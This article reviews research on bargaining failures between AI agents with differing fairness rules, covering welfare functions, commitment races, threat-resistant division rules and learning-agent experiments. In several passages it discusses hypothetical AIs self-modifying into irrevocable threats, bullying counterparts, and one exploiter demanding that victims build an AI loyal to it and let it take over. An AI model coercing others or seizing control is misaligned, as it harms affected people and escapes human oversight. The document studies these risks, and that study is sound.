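# Will AI systems fail to reach bargains because their ideas of fairness differ?

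## How can two fair-minded agents fail to agree?

In a bargaining problem, several agreements would leave every party better off than no agreement, but the parties disagree about which is best. Examples include a union and an employer settling a wage, or two governments dividing the cost of cutting emissions. As companies and states hand more of their negotiating to AI systems, some of these problems will have an AI system on each side. Since about 2020, researchers in AI safety and cooperative AI (the field that studies how machines and people can achieve joint gains) have worried that two such systems might both want a deal and both follow a defensible idea of fairness, yet still end up with less than either idea would have given them.

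Game theorists would call that a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome worse for every party than some deal they could have made. It can happen without malice or stupidity, even in a very small game.

### One game with several fair answers

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a scenario in which two companies train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing how the systems should behave. The game, which comes from that paper, is a lopsided version of a puzzle called "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Each player picks B or S without seeing the other's pick. If both pick B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both pick S, each gets 2. If the picks differ, both get nothing.

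The pair (0, 0) is the disagreement point, which is what each player gets without a deal. Both matched outcomes are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The players could also follow a public coin toss, playing B on heads and S on tails, which would give player 1 an average of 3 and player 2 an average of 1.5.

Which of the three outcomes is fair depends on the welfare function, the rule that scores each outcome by the players' payoffs and selects the one with the highest score. A utilitarian rule adds the payoffs, so B scores highest with 5, followed by the coin toss with 4.5 and S with 4. An egalitarian rule counts only the smaller payoff, so S scores highest with 2, followed by the coin toss with 1.5 and B with 1. John Nash's rule multiplies the two players' gains, so the coin toss scores highest with 3 times 1.5, or 4.5, while B and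 S each score 4.

If one company trains its agent on the utilitarian rule and another trains its agent on the egalitarian rule, the first agent plays B, the second plays S, and both get nothing. Any of the three fair answers would have given each agent at least 1. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and they then looked for it in experiments with learning agents.

The two agents in this story can fail to agree even if neither is using a principle as cover for self-interest. Suppose player 1, who would do best under B, is the egalitarian and plays S, while player 2, who would do best under S, is the utilitarian and plays B. Each chooses the option that is better for the other, and they still get nothing. An agent that follows the coin does a little better against a partner with a fixed choice, since the two match half the time, but the average payoffs are only (2, 0.5)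 against a partner who always plays B and (1, 1) against one who always plays S.

Agreement is much easier in the ordinary version of the game, where the matched outcomes give payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). Swapping the players' names leaves the game unchanged, so a rule that ignores the players' identities gives no reason to prefer either composer. A public coin toss gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5 without lowering the total, and it is optimal under every impartial welfare function. That makes the toss a focal point, an outcome that stands out to all parties so that they can settle on it without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s. In the usual illustration, two strangers who must divide a sum of money without talking both write down "half".

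The public coin matters here because without it, the even-handed Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone) has each player choosing its own favourite three times in five, and pays each only 1.2. Even then, everybody can see what a fair answer would look like. In the lopsided game, swapping the players' names turns (4, 1) into (1, 4), which is not an available outcome, so the even coin toss becomes just one of several candidates for a fair answer.

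Welfare functions do rule out some demands. Suppose a game has two good outcomes, with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 prefers the second, but an impartial welfare function must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players. Player 2 therefore can't appeal to fairness to justify holding out for (1, 11). Fair-minded agents can still fail to agree when their competing demands both pass this test.

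Four rules dominate the literature. In the formulas below, V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs from a deal and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point.

| Rule | The deal it selects | What it assumes | Choice in the lopsided game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | The two parties' payoffs have no common unit, and deals that nobody would choose are irrelevant | Coin toss |
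| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The Pareto-optimal deal whose ratio (V₁ − d₁) / (V₂ − d₂) is closest to (max V₁ − d₁) / (max V₂ − d₂) | Each party's gain should be in proportion to the most it could have hoped for | Coin toss |
| Egalitarian | The Pareto-optimal deal with the largest min{V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂} | Gains are comparable between parties, and the smaller one decides | Both S |
| Utilitarian | Largest V₁ + V₂ | Payoffs add up across parties, and neither their distribution nor the disagreement point matters | Both B |

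(For Kalai–Smorodinsky, the most the players could hope for is 4 and 2, a ratio of two to one, and the coin toss pays 3 and 1.5.)

Stastny and colleagues compare the four rules on five properties that theorists have wanted from such a rule, and none has all five. All four are impartial and select Pareto-optimal deals. But the Nash and utilitarian rules can leave a party worse off when the available payoffs improve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lets an option that nobody takes affect the choice between the others. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules depend on the units in which the parties measure their payoffs.

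That last weakness can make even agents with the same idea of fairness disagree. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by four doesn't change how player 2 would choose, but B now gives (4, 4) and S gives (2, 8). The egalitarian choice changes to B and the utilitarian choice changes to S, while Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky still choose the coin toss. So two companies could both build egalitarian agents that fail to agree because the companies measured player 2's payoffs on different scales. Two Nash bargainers can also disagree. If one of them thinks player 2 would get 0.5 on the original scale without a deal, rather than 0, it will prefer a coin that lands on S three times in four.

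### What the theory of war leaves open

Political scientists have long asked a related question about states. War destroys things that both sides value, so why don't rational leaders agree to a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting? *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, a war would inflict losses worth 20 on each, and the first country has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. Any division that gives the first country more than 40 and less than 80 is better for both than war.

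*Rationalist explanations for war* offers "essentially just two mechanisms" that stop states from finding a bargain. One is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate both. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a bargainer who is unsure of the other side must weigh better terms against a higher risk of refusal, and sometimes the other side refuses. The other mechanism is a commitment problem, in which a state can't credibly promise to honour the bargain later. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because a rising Russia could not credibly promise that it would not use its future strength.

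A third explanation usually joins these two: indivisible stakes, where the parties are fighting over something they can't split. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) applies all three explanations to AI but sets this one aside. The paper is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies conflict between AI systems. Suppose both sides trust a war simulator in which the first side wins with probability p. They can use a single draw from the simulator to decide who gets the whole prize. If the prize is worth d and war costs each side c, their expected payoffs from fighting are pd − c and (1 − p)d − c. Their expected payoffs from the draw are pd and (1 − p)d, so each side saves the cost of war. But the parties must trust the simulator and abide by the draw, which brings back the problems of information and commitment.

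AI could change both of those in either direction. A credible commitment binds one's future behaviour in a way that others can verify or have good reason to believe. Humans make such commitments by signing contracts, staking their reputations or removing their own option to back out. Software might do it by letting the other side read its code. In the standard model, each player submits a program, which is a committed policy that can depend on the other player's policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation becomes stable if both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. However, Clifton notes that AI systems lack the signals that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger, and that they may be hard for others to interpret.

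Bargaining could still fail even if AI removed both of Fearon's mechanisms. In the territory example, both countries would then know that the first has a 60% chance of winning and that war would cost each of them 20, and both could make binding commitments. But the first believes a fair division follows strength, so it demands 60, while the second believes equal claims deserve equal shares, so it demands 50. The demands total 110, and the territory is worth only 100. If each country has already committed to fight rather than accept less, they go to war, which is worth 40 to the first and 20 to the second. Both would have been better off with either country's idea of a fair division.

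Fearon's argument establishes that a range of acceptable deals exists, but the parties still have to agree on one of them. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, two agents make only fully credible commitments and have no private information in Fearon's sense, yet they can still lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% of a resource for one and 70% for the other. This can happen because each may commit before it knows what the other has committed to, and in some situations each gains by committing first (a commitment race). The essay treats imperfect credibility and private information as complications that would not change which remedies look most promising. One of these remedies is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

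Not knowing the other side's fairness rule is a lack of information in the everyday sense, so a defender of the two-mechanism view could fairly ask why it doesn't count as private information. But in the theory, private information concerns capabilities and resolve. Verifying every missile and every budget would not have helped the two countries above, because they would still have lacked a correct forecast of each other's behaviour. Game theory normally assumes that players have such a forecast. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that a Nash equilibrium presupposes that each player correctly predicts what the others will do. Without that assumption, a player can know another's payoffs and still not know what they will demand.

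More sophisticated commitments reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Clifton sketches one in which each agent threatens harm only if the other refuses a particular split, instead of threatening harm unless it gets the whole prize. Many splits would leave both agents better off than an exchange of all-or-nothing threats, so the agents need a bargaining solution to choose among them. If both use the same one, they avoid carrying out any threats. The scheme can fail if one uses Nash and the other Kalai–Smorodinsky, or even if they just estimate the payoffs slightly differently. (Those two solutions agree in the lopsided concert game, but not in general.) Clifton suggests committing to a longer procedure with alternating offers, which seems sensible, though the agents then have to agree on the procedure.

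### Who raised the worry, and how likely they think it is

The concern reached AI research mainly through a few documents, and they make weaker claims about probability than their tone might suggest.

Clifton's January 2020 agenda bases its case on the size of the stakes. It argues that losses from failed bargains "may massively increase with the capabilities of the actors involved", because more powerful parties have more to destroy. It also expects AI to change three abilities that matter in negotiation: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or building successors, and modeling the other side. On likelihood, it says only that its authors "are not confident" that peaceful bargaining methods will come into use by default. One reason is that human overseers may dictate how the systems bargain, and humans don't reliably bargain rationally. The agenda adds that training that resembles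 evolution could produce humanlike heuristics, and that even rational agents may aim at different equilibria. Early engineering choices, such as how transparent a system is to its counterparts, may also determine which peaceful methods are available later. The agenda gives no numerical estimates.

Dafoe and colleagues, writing in December 2020 from Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo, had the broader aim of establishing cooperation as a research field within AI. They separate the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem between principals who want different things. Solving the first does not solve the second, because two perfectly obedient negotiators would still represent principals who disagree. They also don't think that talking guarantees agreement. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and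 each wants the other to swerve, a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard, so the players may crash however much they talk. The paper claims only that this can happen. It also argues that cooperation depends on existing conventions and precedents, so early AI deployments could lock in bad ones. That is a reason to start work soon, even if the chance of failure is modest.

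Hammond and colleagues come closest to predicting whether the risk will grow or shrink. They call a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, though it may still cause harm in the near term. They are more pessimistic about conflict, where the tension between the agents' goals and the desired outcome may make results worse as capabilities improve. They think it is far from guaranteed that delegating to more advanced agents will increase cooperation.

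Disagreement about fairness is a form of conflict, since the parties want different deals, but it resembles miscoordination in that both would be glad to agree on one. Hammond and colleagues treat it as conflict, in which agents must choose among several rational but incompatible ways to interact. They also explain why better communication might not be enough. A common language can settle an arbitrary convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. When interests diverge, cooperation also depends on what each agent believes the others will accept, and an agent that trained against too narrow a range of negotiating partners may be badly overconfident in those beliefs.

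Allan Dafoe and Jesse Clifton both co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the lopsided concert game, and Clifton also helped organise the 2025 report. The sources' agreement that the problem deserves attention is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. None of the passages above is a forecast. Hammond and colleagues write that understanding how likely and severe multi-agent risks are will require new evaluation methods, because developers still test their systems mostly in isolation.

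## Would highly capable AIs settle on compatible demands by themselves?

An AI capable enough to bargain over high stakes would presumably know that incompatible demands leave everyone worse off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this knowledge might not be enough to prevent them.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how the situation arose. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating, and it gives in whenever resisting would leave it worse off. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. Concern for reputation usually restrains this behavior,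 since a child who hands over lunch money today can expect the same demand tomorrow, but high enough stakes can outweigh that concern.

Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of clock time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns, or even thinks, much about the other. As a group they would do better to learn more before committing, because if both commit in ignorance, neither can back down.

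Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet and are locked into all-out war. The two solutions can be far apart. Suppose the AIs must divide ten units of computing power, and the second can use at most five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6.67 and the second 3.33, because the first could use all ten units, twice the second's maximum. If the first AI uses Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second uses Nash, each will regard the share the other considers fair as bullying.

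The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar trap in 1984, in a passage that a commenter quotes below Kokotajlo's post. Two people share a desert island, and one of them, who always carries out threats, forces the other to work by threatening to blow up the island. The victim escapes by becoming someone who ignores all threats, which makes threats pointless. But the bomber forgets that the victim has changed and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The victim refuses, the bomber blows up the island, and both die.

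Kokotajlo argues that brutal threats and destructive fights, though fairly rare among humans today, could be more common among AIs. An AI could bind itself for life by editing its own code, and could prove to others that it had done so. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet anyone who cares about their reputation. He thinks the stakes justify much more thought, but he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

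Another commenter objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. If one driver is blindfolded, the other has no reason to throw out their steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver can't see them do it. Kokotajlo replied that putting on the blindfold is also much like a commitment to act on one's prior guesses whatever the other driver does.

### Refusing unfair demands at the right rate

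Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to work on AI alignment, thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent. He illustrates a better response with the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts the proposal or rejects it, in which case both get nothing.

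Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer's expected payoff is then just under 6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would do slightly better by asking for $5. Committing to the $6 demand earlier doesn't help, because the responder still accepts with the same probability. In general, a responder who thinks the proposer deserves *f* accepts a demand for *x* with probability just under *f*/*x*. The table rounds off the "just under".

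| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $8.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $6.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $5.56 |

A proposer that doesn't believe its own demand is fair has no reason to go below the first row. But one that sincerely thinks $6 is fair may hold out for it, because it thinks the responder is asking for too much. The two then expect about $8.33 between them instead of $10, or about $6.25 if the sincere demand is for $8. Compared with an even split, the responder who enforces the rule bears the whole loss. If the roles are reversed, the agent that thinks it deserves $6 will accept an even split with probability just under 4/5, which lowers the expected total to about $8.

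The rule removes the incentive to overreach and limits but doesn't eliminate the damage from honest disagreement. The same is true when refusal means a fight. If a fight would cost each side $10, the responder can cancel the proposer's gain from a $6 demand by refusing one time in sixteen, which leaves an expected total of about $8.13. A worse fight would require even fewer refusals, and the expected loss would stay at around $2 or less. But the chance of a fight never reaches zero, which matters a great deal if the fight is a war between powerful AIs.

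An older scheme of Yudkowsky's would waste less. Each agent starts with the deal it considers fair, then offers deals that are each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should agree on a deal between their starting points, and neither gains by starting with a larger demand.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes for CLR, accepts that this works if both agents agree to the procedure. But in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he describes an AI called Clippy that might refuse. Clippy is confident that its counterpart, Friendly, will back down. It also fears that the procedure would encourage Friendly to demand more, knowing that the worst conflict was ruled out. Friendly could promise not to do that, but Clippy would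 have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

DiGiovanni also argues that committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are solves bargaining only if nearly all capable agents do the same, or if the other side chooses its policy as a best response to yours. He sees no reason to be sure that the other side will best-respond. An agent that commits to fairness declines to adjust to its counterpart because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the counterpart may decline for the same reason.

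Whether Yudkowsky's rule deters high demands depends on how the other agents behave. Suppose one agent in ten gives in to any demand, while the rest follow the rule and accept an $8 demand only often enough that it earns $4.90 on average. Demanding $8 then earns an average of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4.90 = $5.21, which is more than asking for $5 would earn. To remove that gain, the rule-followers would have to accept no more than 58.3% of the time, which would increase the expected loss from every sincere disagreement.

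Another critic argued that a counterpart could check what you consider fair and punish you according to how far your view is from its own, so that you would do best to adopt its view. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents won't reward attempts to be more sophisticated than they are, and will simply refuse such offers. The critic replied that this refusal is itself a standard of fairness, and asked why most superintelligences should share it. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Yudkowsky's policy looks sensible, but its good properties as a shared norm don't establish that everyone will adopt it.

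### A fair share that threats can't change

Agents would disagree less if they could all independently derive the same division from mathematics. In 2022, a researcher writing as Diffractor proposed a candidate for such a division, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value.

The rule's main appeal is that it resists threats. If every player were given buttons that destroy other players' payoffs at no loss to whoever presses them, a threat-resistant rule would still assign everyone the same payoffs as before, so nobody would gain by acquiring the buttons. An older rule, the CoCo value, is not threat-resistant. It starts from the outcome that would result if each player tried to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, then splits the gains from cooperating evenly, so a player that can do more damage to the other gets a higher payoff.

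For two players who can pay each other, the ROSE value is each player's average payoff over two cases, one in which player 1 moves first and one in which player 2 does. The first mover picks a move, knowing that the other player would normally respond with whatever is best for themselves. The first mover pays the other player just enough to choose the response with the highest combined payoff instead, and keeps the rest. Let S₁ be the most that player 1 can keep this way when moving first, and S₂ the most that player 2 can. If M is the largest combined payoff available, the second mover gets M minus what the first mover keeps. The average is then ½S₁ + ½(M − S₂) for player 1 and ½S₂ + ½(M − S₁) for player 2.

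Suppose Alice can only pay Bob, who has two options. The first gives Bob $4 and Alice nothing, and the second gives Bob $3 and Alice $7. Alice can keep $6 if she moves first, Bob can keep $4 if he does, and M is $10. The ROSE value is therefore $6 for Alice and $4 for Bob, so Bob takes the second option and Alice pays him $1. The CoCo value would be $3 for Alice and $7 for Bob. If Bob acquires a button that destroys $20 of Alice's payoff, his CoCo value rises to $17 and Alice loses $7, but the ROSE value stays the same.

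Diffractor proved that, when one player can only pay the other, this is the only answer that meets five fairly natural conditions, including threat resistance and a guarantee that no player gets less than it could secure alone. The case for convergence is weaker in other settings. Diffractor can extend the proof to two players who both act, but isn't entirely satisfied with the conditions this requires. Conditional threats, which hurt the other player only if it chooses something the threatener dislikes, can still win concessions. And when players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE points. Diffractor tentatively suggests bargaining over those points, with each round improving the outcome players fall back on if talks fail.

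Some agents would also have reason to dislike the result. A commenter gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away. The ROSE value gives the baker about one cent, however much the customer wants bread. The baker could avoid this by making a deal before baking, but a baker who didn't might well prefer another rule.

Agents that want a focal point could still settle on the ROSE value. In his 2023 essay, DiGiovanni is not very excited about finding more attractive solutions of this kind, because he thinks the harder problem is that an agent has an incentive not to accept any even-handed bargain.

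### Does a general solution exist?

Wei Dai, the computer scientist who devised updateless decision theory, doubts that anyone has a solution even in principle. (An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its present circumstances.) He has worked on the problem intermittently since 2009 and thinks others got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even informally. Dai finds it just as plausible that clever agents would all try to win the race, or end up with a messy mix of racing and trading.

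Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He agreed that there is a basic structural issue he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need, not deriving one from first principles. So he is confident because he expects very smart agents to find something better than mutual ruin. He had the same suspicion about the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and it led him to invent a new decision theory. But the players in that game agree that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, whereas bargainers want different deals.

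Kokotajlo is now more optimistic than his original post might suggest. He expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle commitment races well, but he is less sure about the AIs people will actually build, because developers might build an AI around a textbook decision theory, or it might absorb bad ideas while it is still immature. But bullying isn't worthwhile if many potential victims won't give in, and most minds will have picked up some defences against exploitation from evolution, culture or training. An AI could also avoid thinking about what its adversaries might commit to until it has found a sound bargaining policy. He expects AIs to build societies at least as good at cooperating as dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional utopia, though he still ranks the problem among his top priorities.

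Dai thought that was too optimistic, because humans often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from humans or defer to them might do no better. Kokotajlo accepted the point about deference. He added that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. Dai worried that superintelligent exploiters could demand far more than human ones, for instance that their victims build an AI loyal to the exploiter and let it take over.

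### Three ways to avoid a clash

DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) makes the most detailed case that capable AIs could still clash. It keeps the assumptions of his earlier essay *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them, and DiGiovanni considers three ways they might guarantee compatible demands.

Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, perhaps on a trusted server. But Alice can anticipate this and add a clause that demands more if Bob looked first, since someone who looks is probably planning to adapt. If she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and commit to a high demand once he has looked. Bob must then choose between looking, which gets him a safe but worse deal, and making a demand without looking, which risks conflict. Suppose looking would get him $3, while a blind demand for $5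 would succeed 70% of the time and otherwise leave him with nothing. The blind demand is worth $3.50 on average, more than he would get by looking.

The economics paper *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a related situation, in which one player claims some resources and another sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though both players know each other's preferences perfectly, and noisier observation makes it more likely. Clearer observation would presumably help Alice and Bob too, but Bob may not want to be the one who observes the other's demand.

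Bob could instead commit blindly to a program that makes an initial demand, checks whether it clashes with Alice's, and lowers it if so. This has the same problem, because Alice gains by adding a clause that demands more from any program that backs down after a clash. Bob may therefore prefer one that doesn't back down.

Alice and Bob might still reach compatible demands if they reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as determining the other's. If Bob thinks that his choosing a fair demand means Alice will choose one too, he has no reason to gamble. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can endorse the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the problem, which evidence they notice and how they approximate ideal reasoning. In a 2023 essay, he adds that the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so AIs with different histories may learn different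 methods. They may also have to make high-stakes commitments before they are capable enough for their methods to converge.

In his view, updatelessness doesn't restore the guarantee. It can save an agent from a commitment made only out of ignorance, such as one made without considering some other impartial solution. But two updateless agents that both avoid being influenced by each other's demands are back in a game of Chicken. This also weakens the argument in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) that no real deadline forces an agent to commit before it has thought the problem through, because time to think doesn't help an agent that expects to do worse if it learns what the other side has decided.

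### Would they predict each other anyway?

In standard bargaining theory, rational players reach a Nash equilibrium, which requires them to predict each other correctly. DiGiovanni thinks correct prediction is the difficult part and shouldn't be assumed. AIs could choose from an enormous range of conditional commitments, so they would start out uncertain about each other, and they would have reasons, described above, not to resolve that uncertainty before committing.

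A defender of equilibrium can argue that rational agents have well-calibrated beliefs because they can study each other's past behaviour. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a similar result in 1993. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour may not show what an agent will do now. Bob's earlier choices reflected his beliefs about others at the time, which have presumably changed since. The earlier interactions may also have involved lower stakes or stronger legal protections, so it's unclear how Alice should extrapolate from them.

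If a rational agent predicts another by asking what it would do in the other's place, it assumes that there is only one rational choice, as the economist David Pearce pointed out in 1984. DiGiovanni expects something more like clusters of similar reasoners, who can predict others in their own cluster but not those outside it. In response to the claim that real agents behave as equilibrium models predict, he says that humans routinely deviate from those models even in simple games. He would rather ask what AIs are likely to believe about each other, and why, than assume that their beliefs are correct.

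In the 2023 essay he still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in general, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he thinks the usual arguments for this expectation are too weak to support much confidence, given how varied AIs' values and beliefs could be. He doesn't think that miscoordination is inevitable, or that it's always rational to risk conflict.

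Whether AIs would settle on compatible demands by themselves affects how much humans can leave for them to work out. A commenter on the essay suggested that future superintelligences would be better at solving these problems and have strong reasons to. DiGiovanni agrees that some of the work can wait. But skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee skill at handling commitment races, and early AIs may face these races before thinking carefully about them. People might also lock bad policies into those AIs, for example by training them to insist on a fair share with no other safeguard.

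## What happens when existing AI systems have to coordinate or divide something?

Researchers have built small agents that each follow only one idea of fairness and had them play a game together. They trained the agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The main experiments date from 2020 and 2021, before most AI agents were based on language models, but they are still the most direct tests of what happens when agents with different ideas of fairness interact.

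### Learning agents with unfamiliar partners

Self-play means testing agents with the partners they learned with, and cross-play means testing them with partners that learned separately. The scores can differ greatly even when all the agents have the same goal. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Separately trained pairs will probably settle on different levers, so if they swap partners, they match only about one time in nine. Strangers would do better to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

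Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. Other-play, a training method proposed by Hu and colleagues, assumes that the partner may have relabelled any interchangeable options. The agent can't rely on an arbitrary choice among the nine levers, so it learns to choose the tenth. Other-play doesn't help much with bargaining. In the lopsided concert game, B and S have different payoffs and aren't interchangeable, so the method doesn't rule out either.

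Agents that learn together can coordinate even when they prefer different outcomes. Raphael Köster and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). Every agent in their game did better if the group converged on one outcome, but subgroups preferred different ones. The agents still formed conventions, and some worked against their own preferred outcome when coordination required it. But these conventions came from shared training, which two separately built negotiators would lack.

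### What happened when the fairness rules differed

Stastny and colleagues tested separately trained agents in four games. Two of them, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player each get 1 point for any coin they pick up but lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. The other two games, a repeated version of the lopsided concert game and an asymmetric Coin Game, were bargaining problems.

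In the asymmetric Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. The players can collect the "Cooperation" coin only by stepping onto it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player whose colour matches the "Disagreement" coin can collect it. The total payoff is highest if the players always take the Cooperation coin. Under a rule that also penalises inequality, the worse-off player would sometimes get to take a Disagreement coin.

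Some of the agents used an algorithm called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which accounts for how an agent's own learning will change what its partner learns but has no explicit fairness rule. Other agents used a form of tit-for-tat. Each of these learned a cooperative policy that maximised a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimised the partner's reward. It switched to the punishment policy if it detected defection. The welfare function was either utilitarian, which adds the payoffs, or "inequity-averse", which also subtracts a penalty for the gap between them.

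The agents generally cooperated with unfamiliar partners in the social dilemmas. In the bargaining problems, performance fell slightly when separately trained partners had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. LOLA agents also failed in the concert game because separate training runs had converged on different outcomes, even though nobody had given the agents conflicting rules.

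In the asymmetric Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents' scores depended heavily on which player had which rule. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the outcome was optimal under at least one of the two welfare functions.

| | Other player utilitarian | Other player inequity-averse | Other player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One player utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **One player inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
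| **One player accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian paired with an inequity-averse agent scores 0.12 when the inequity-averse agent is in the worse position and 0.92 when the roles are reversed. In the first case, the inequity-averse agent probably takes Disagreement coins that it considers its due, and its utilitarian partner punishes it for defecting. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing moves that served an impartial rule. A utilitarian in the worse position leaves those coins alone, so its partner has nothing to punish. So in this game, unlike the concert game, different ideas of fairness seem to cause serious trouble only when each agent's idea favours itself.

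Stastny and colleagues call agents that accept either rule "norm-adaptive". Such an agent starts with one rule, or welfare function, from its set. If its partner seems to be following a different one, it chooses again at random from the set, and it punishes only what it still regards as defection. Making one agent norm-adaptive raises the score from 0.12 to 0.91 or 0.69, depending on which agent it is. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

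But a flexible agent can be exploited. If it accepts either rule and its partner accepts only the inequity-averse one, it will end up following its partner's rule. DiGiovanni's program that lowers its demand after a clash has the same weakness.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better engineering can't completely remove this tradeoff. Suppose player 1 in the concert game wants both to play B, with payoffs of (4, 1), and player 2 wants both to play S, with payoffs of (2, 2). To avoid rewarding stubbornness, player 1's policy can't let a stubborn player 2 get more than the 1 per round it would get by agreeing to B, and player 2's policy can't let a stubborn player 1 get more than the 2 it would get by agreeing to S. If both policies meet this condition and the players clash, player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, and they may get much less.

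These experiments show that normative disagreement can ruin cooperation between agents that each cooperate well with familiar partners. They give little evidence about how often this would happen, because the researchers chose the conflicting rules and picked games in which those rules lead to different choices. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators often don't.

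### Do language models notice the same focal points?

Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so they might share focal points that separately trained game players don't. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 20 models, using 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants had to pick an answer, guess what a partner would pick, or try to give the same answer as a partner, all without communicating. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score about 1 and perfect coordination on a question with five options scores 5.

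The main comparison pooled seven open models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. When simply picking an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did, because people's tastes vary. When the task was to guess or coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Asked to choose among winning money, champagne, chocolate, a trophy or nothing, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. For a list of years, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

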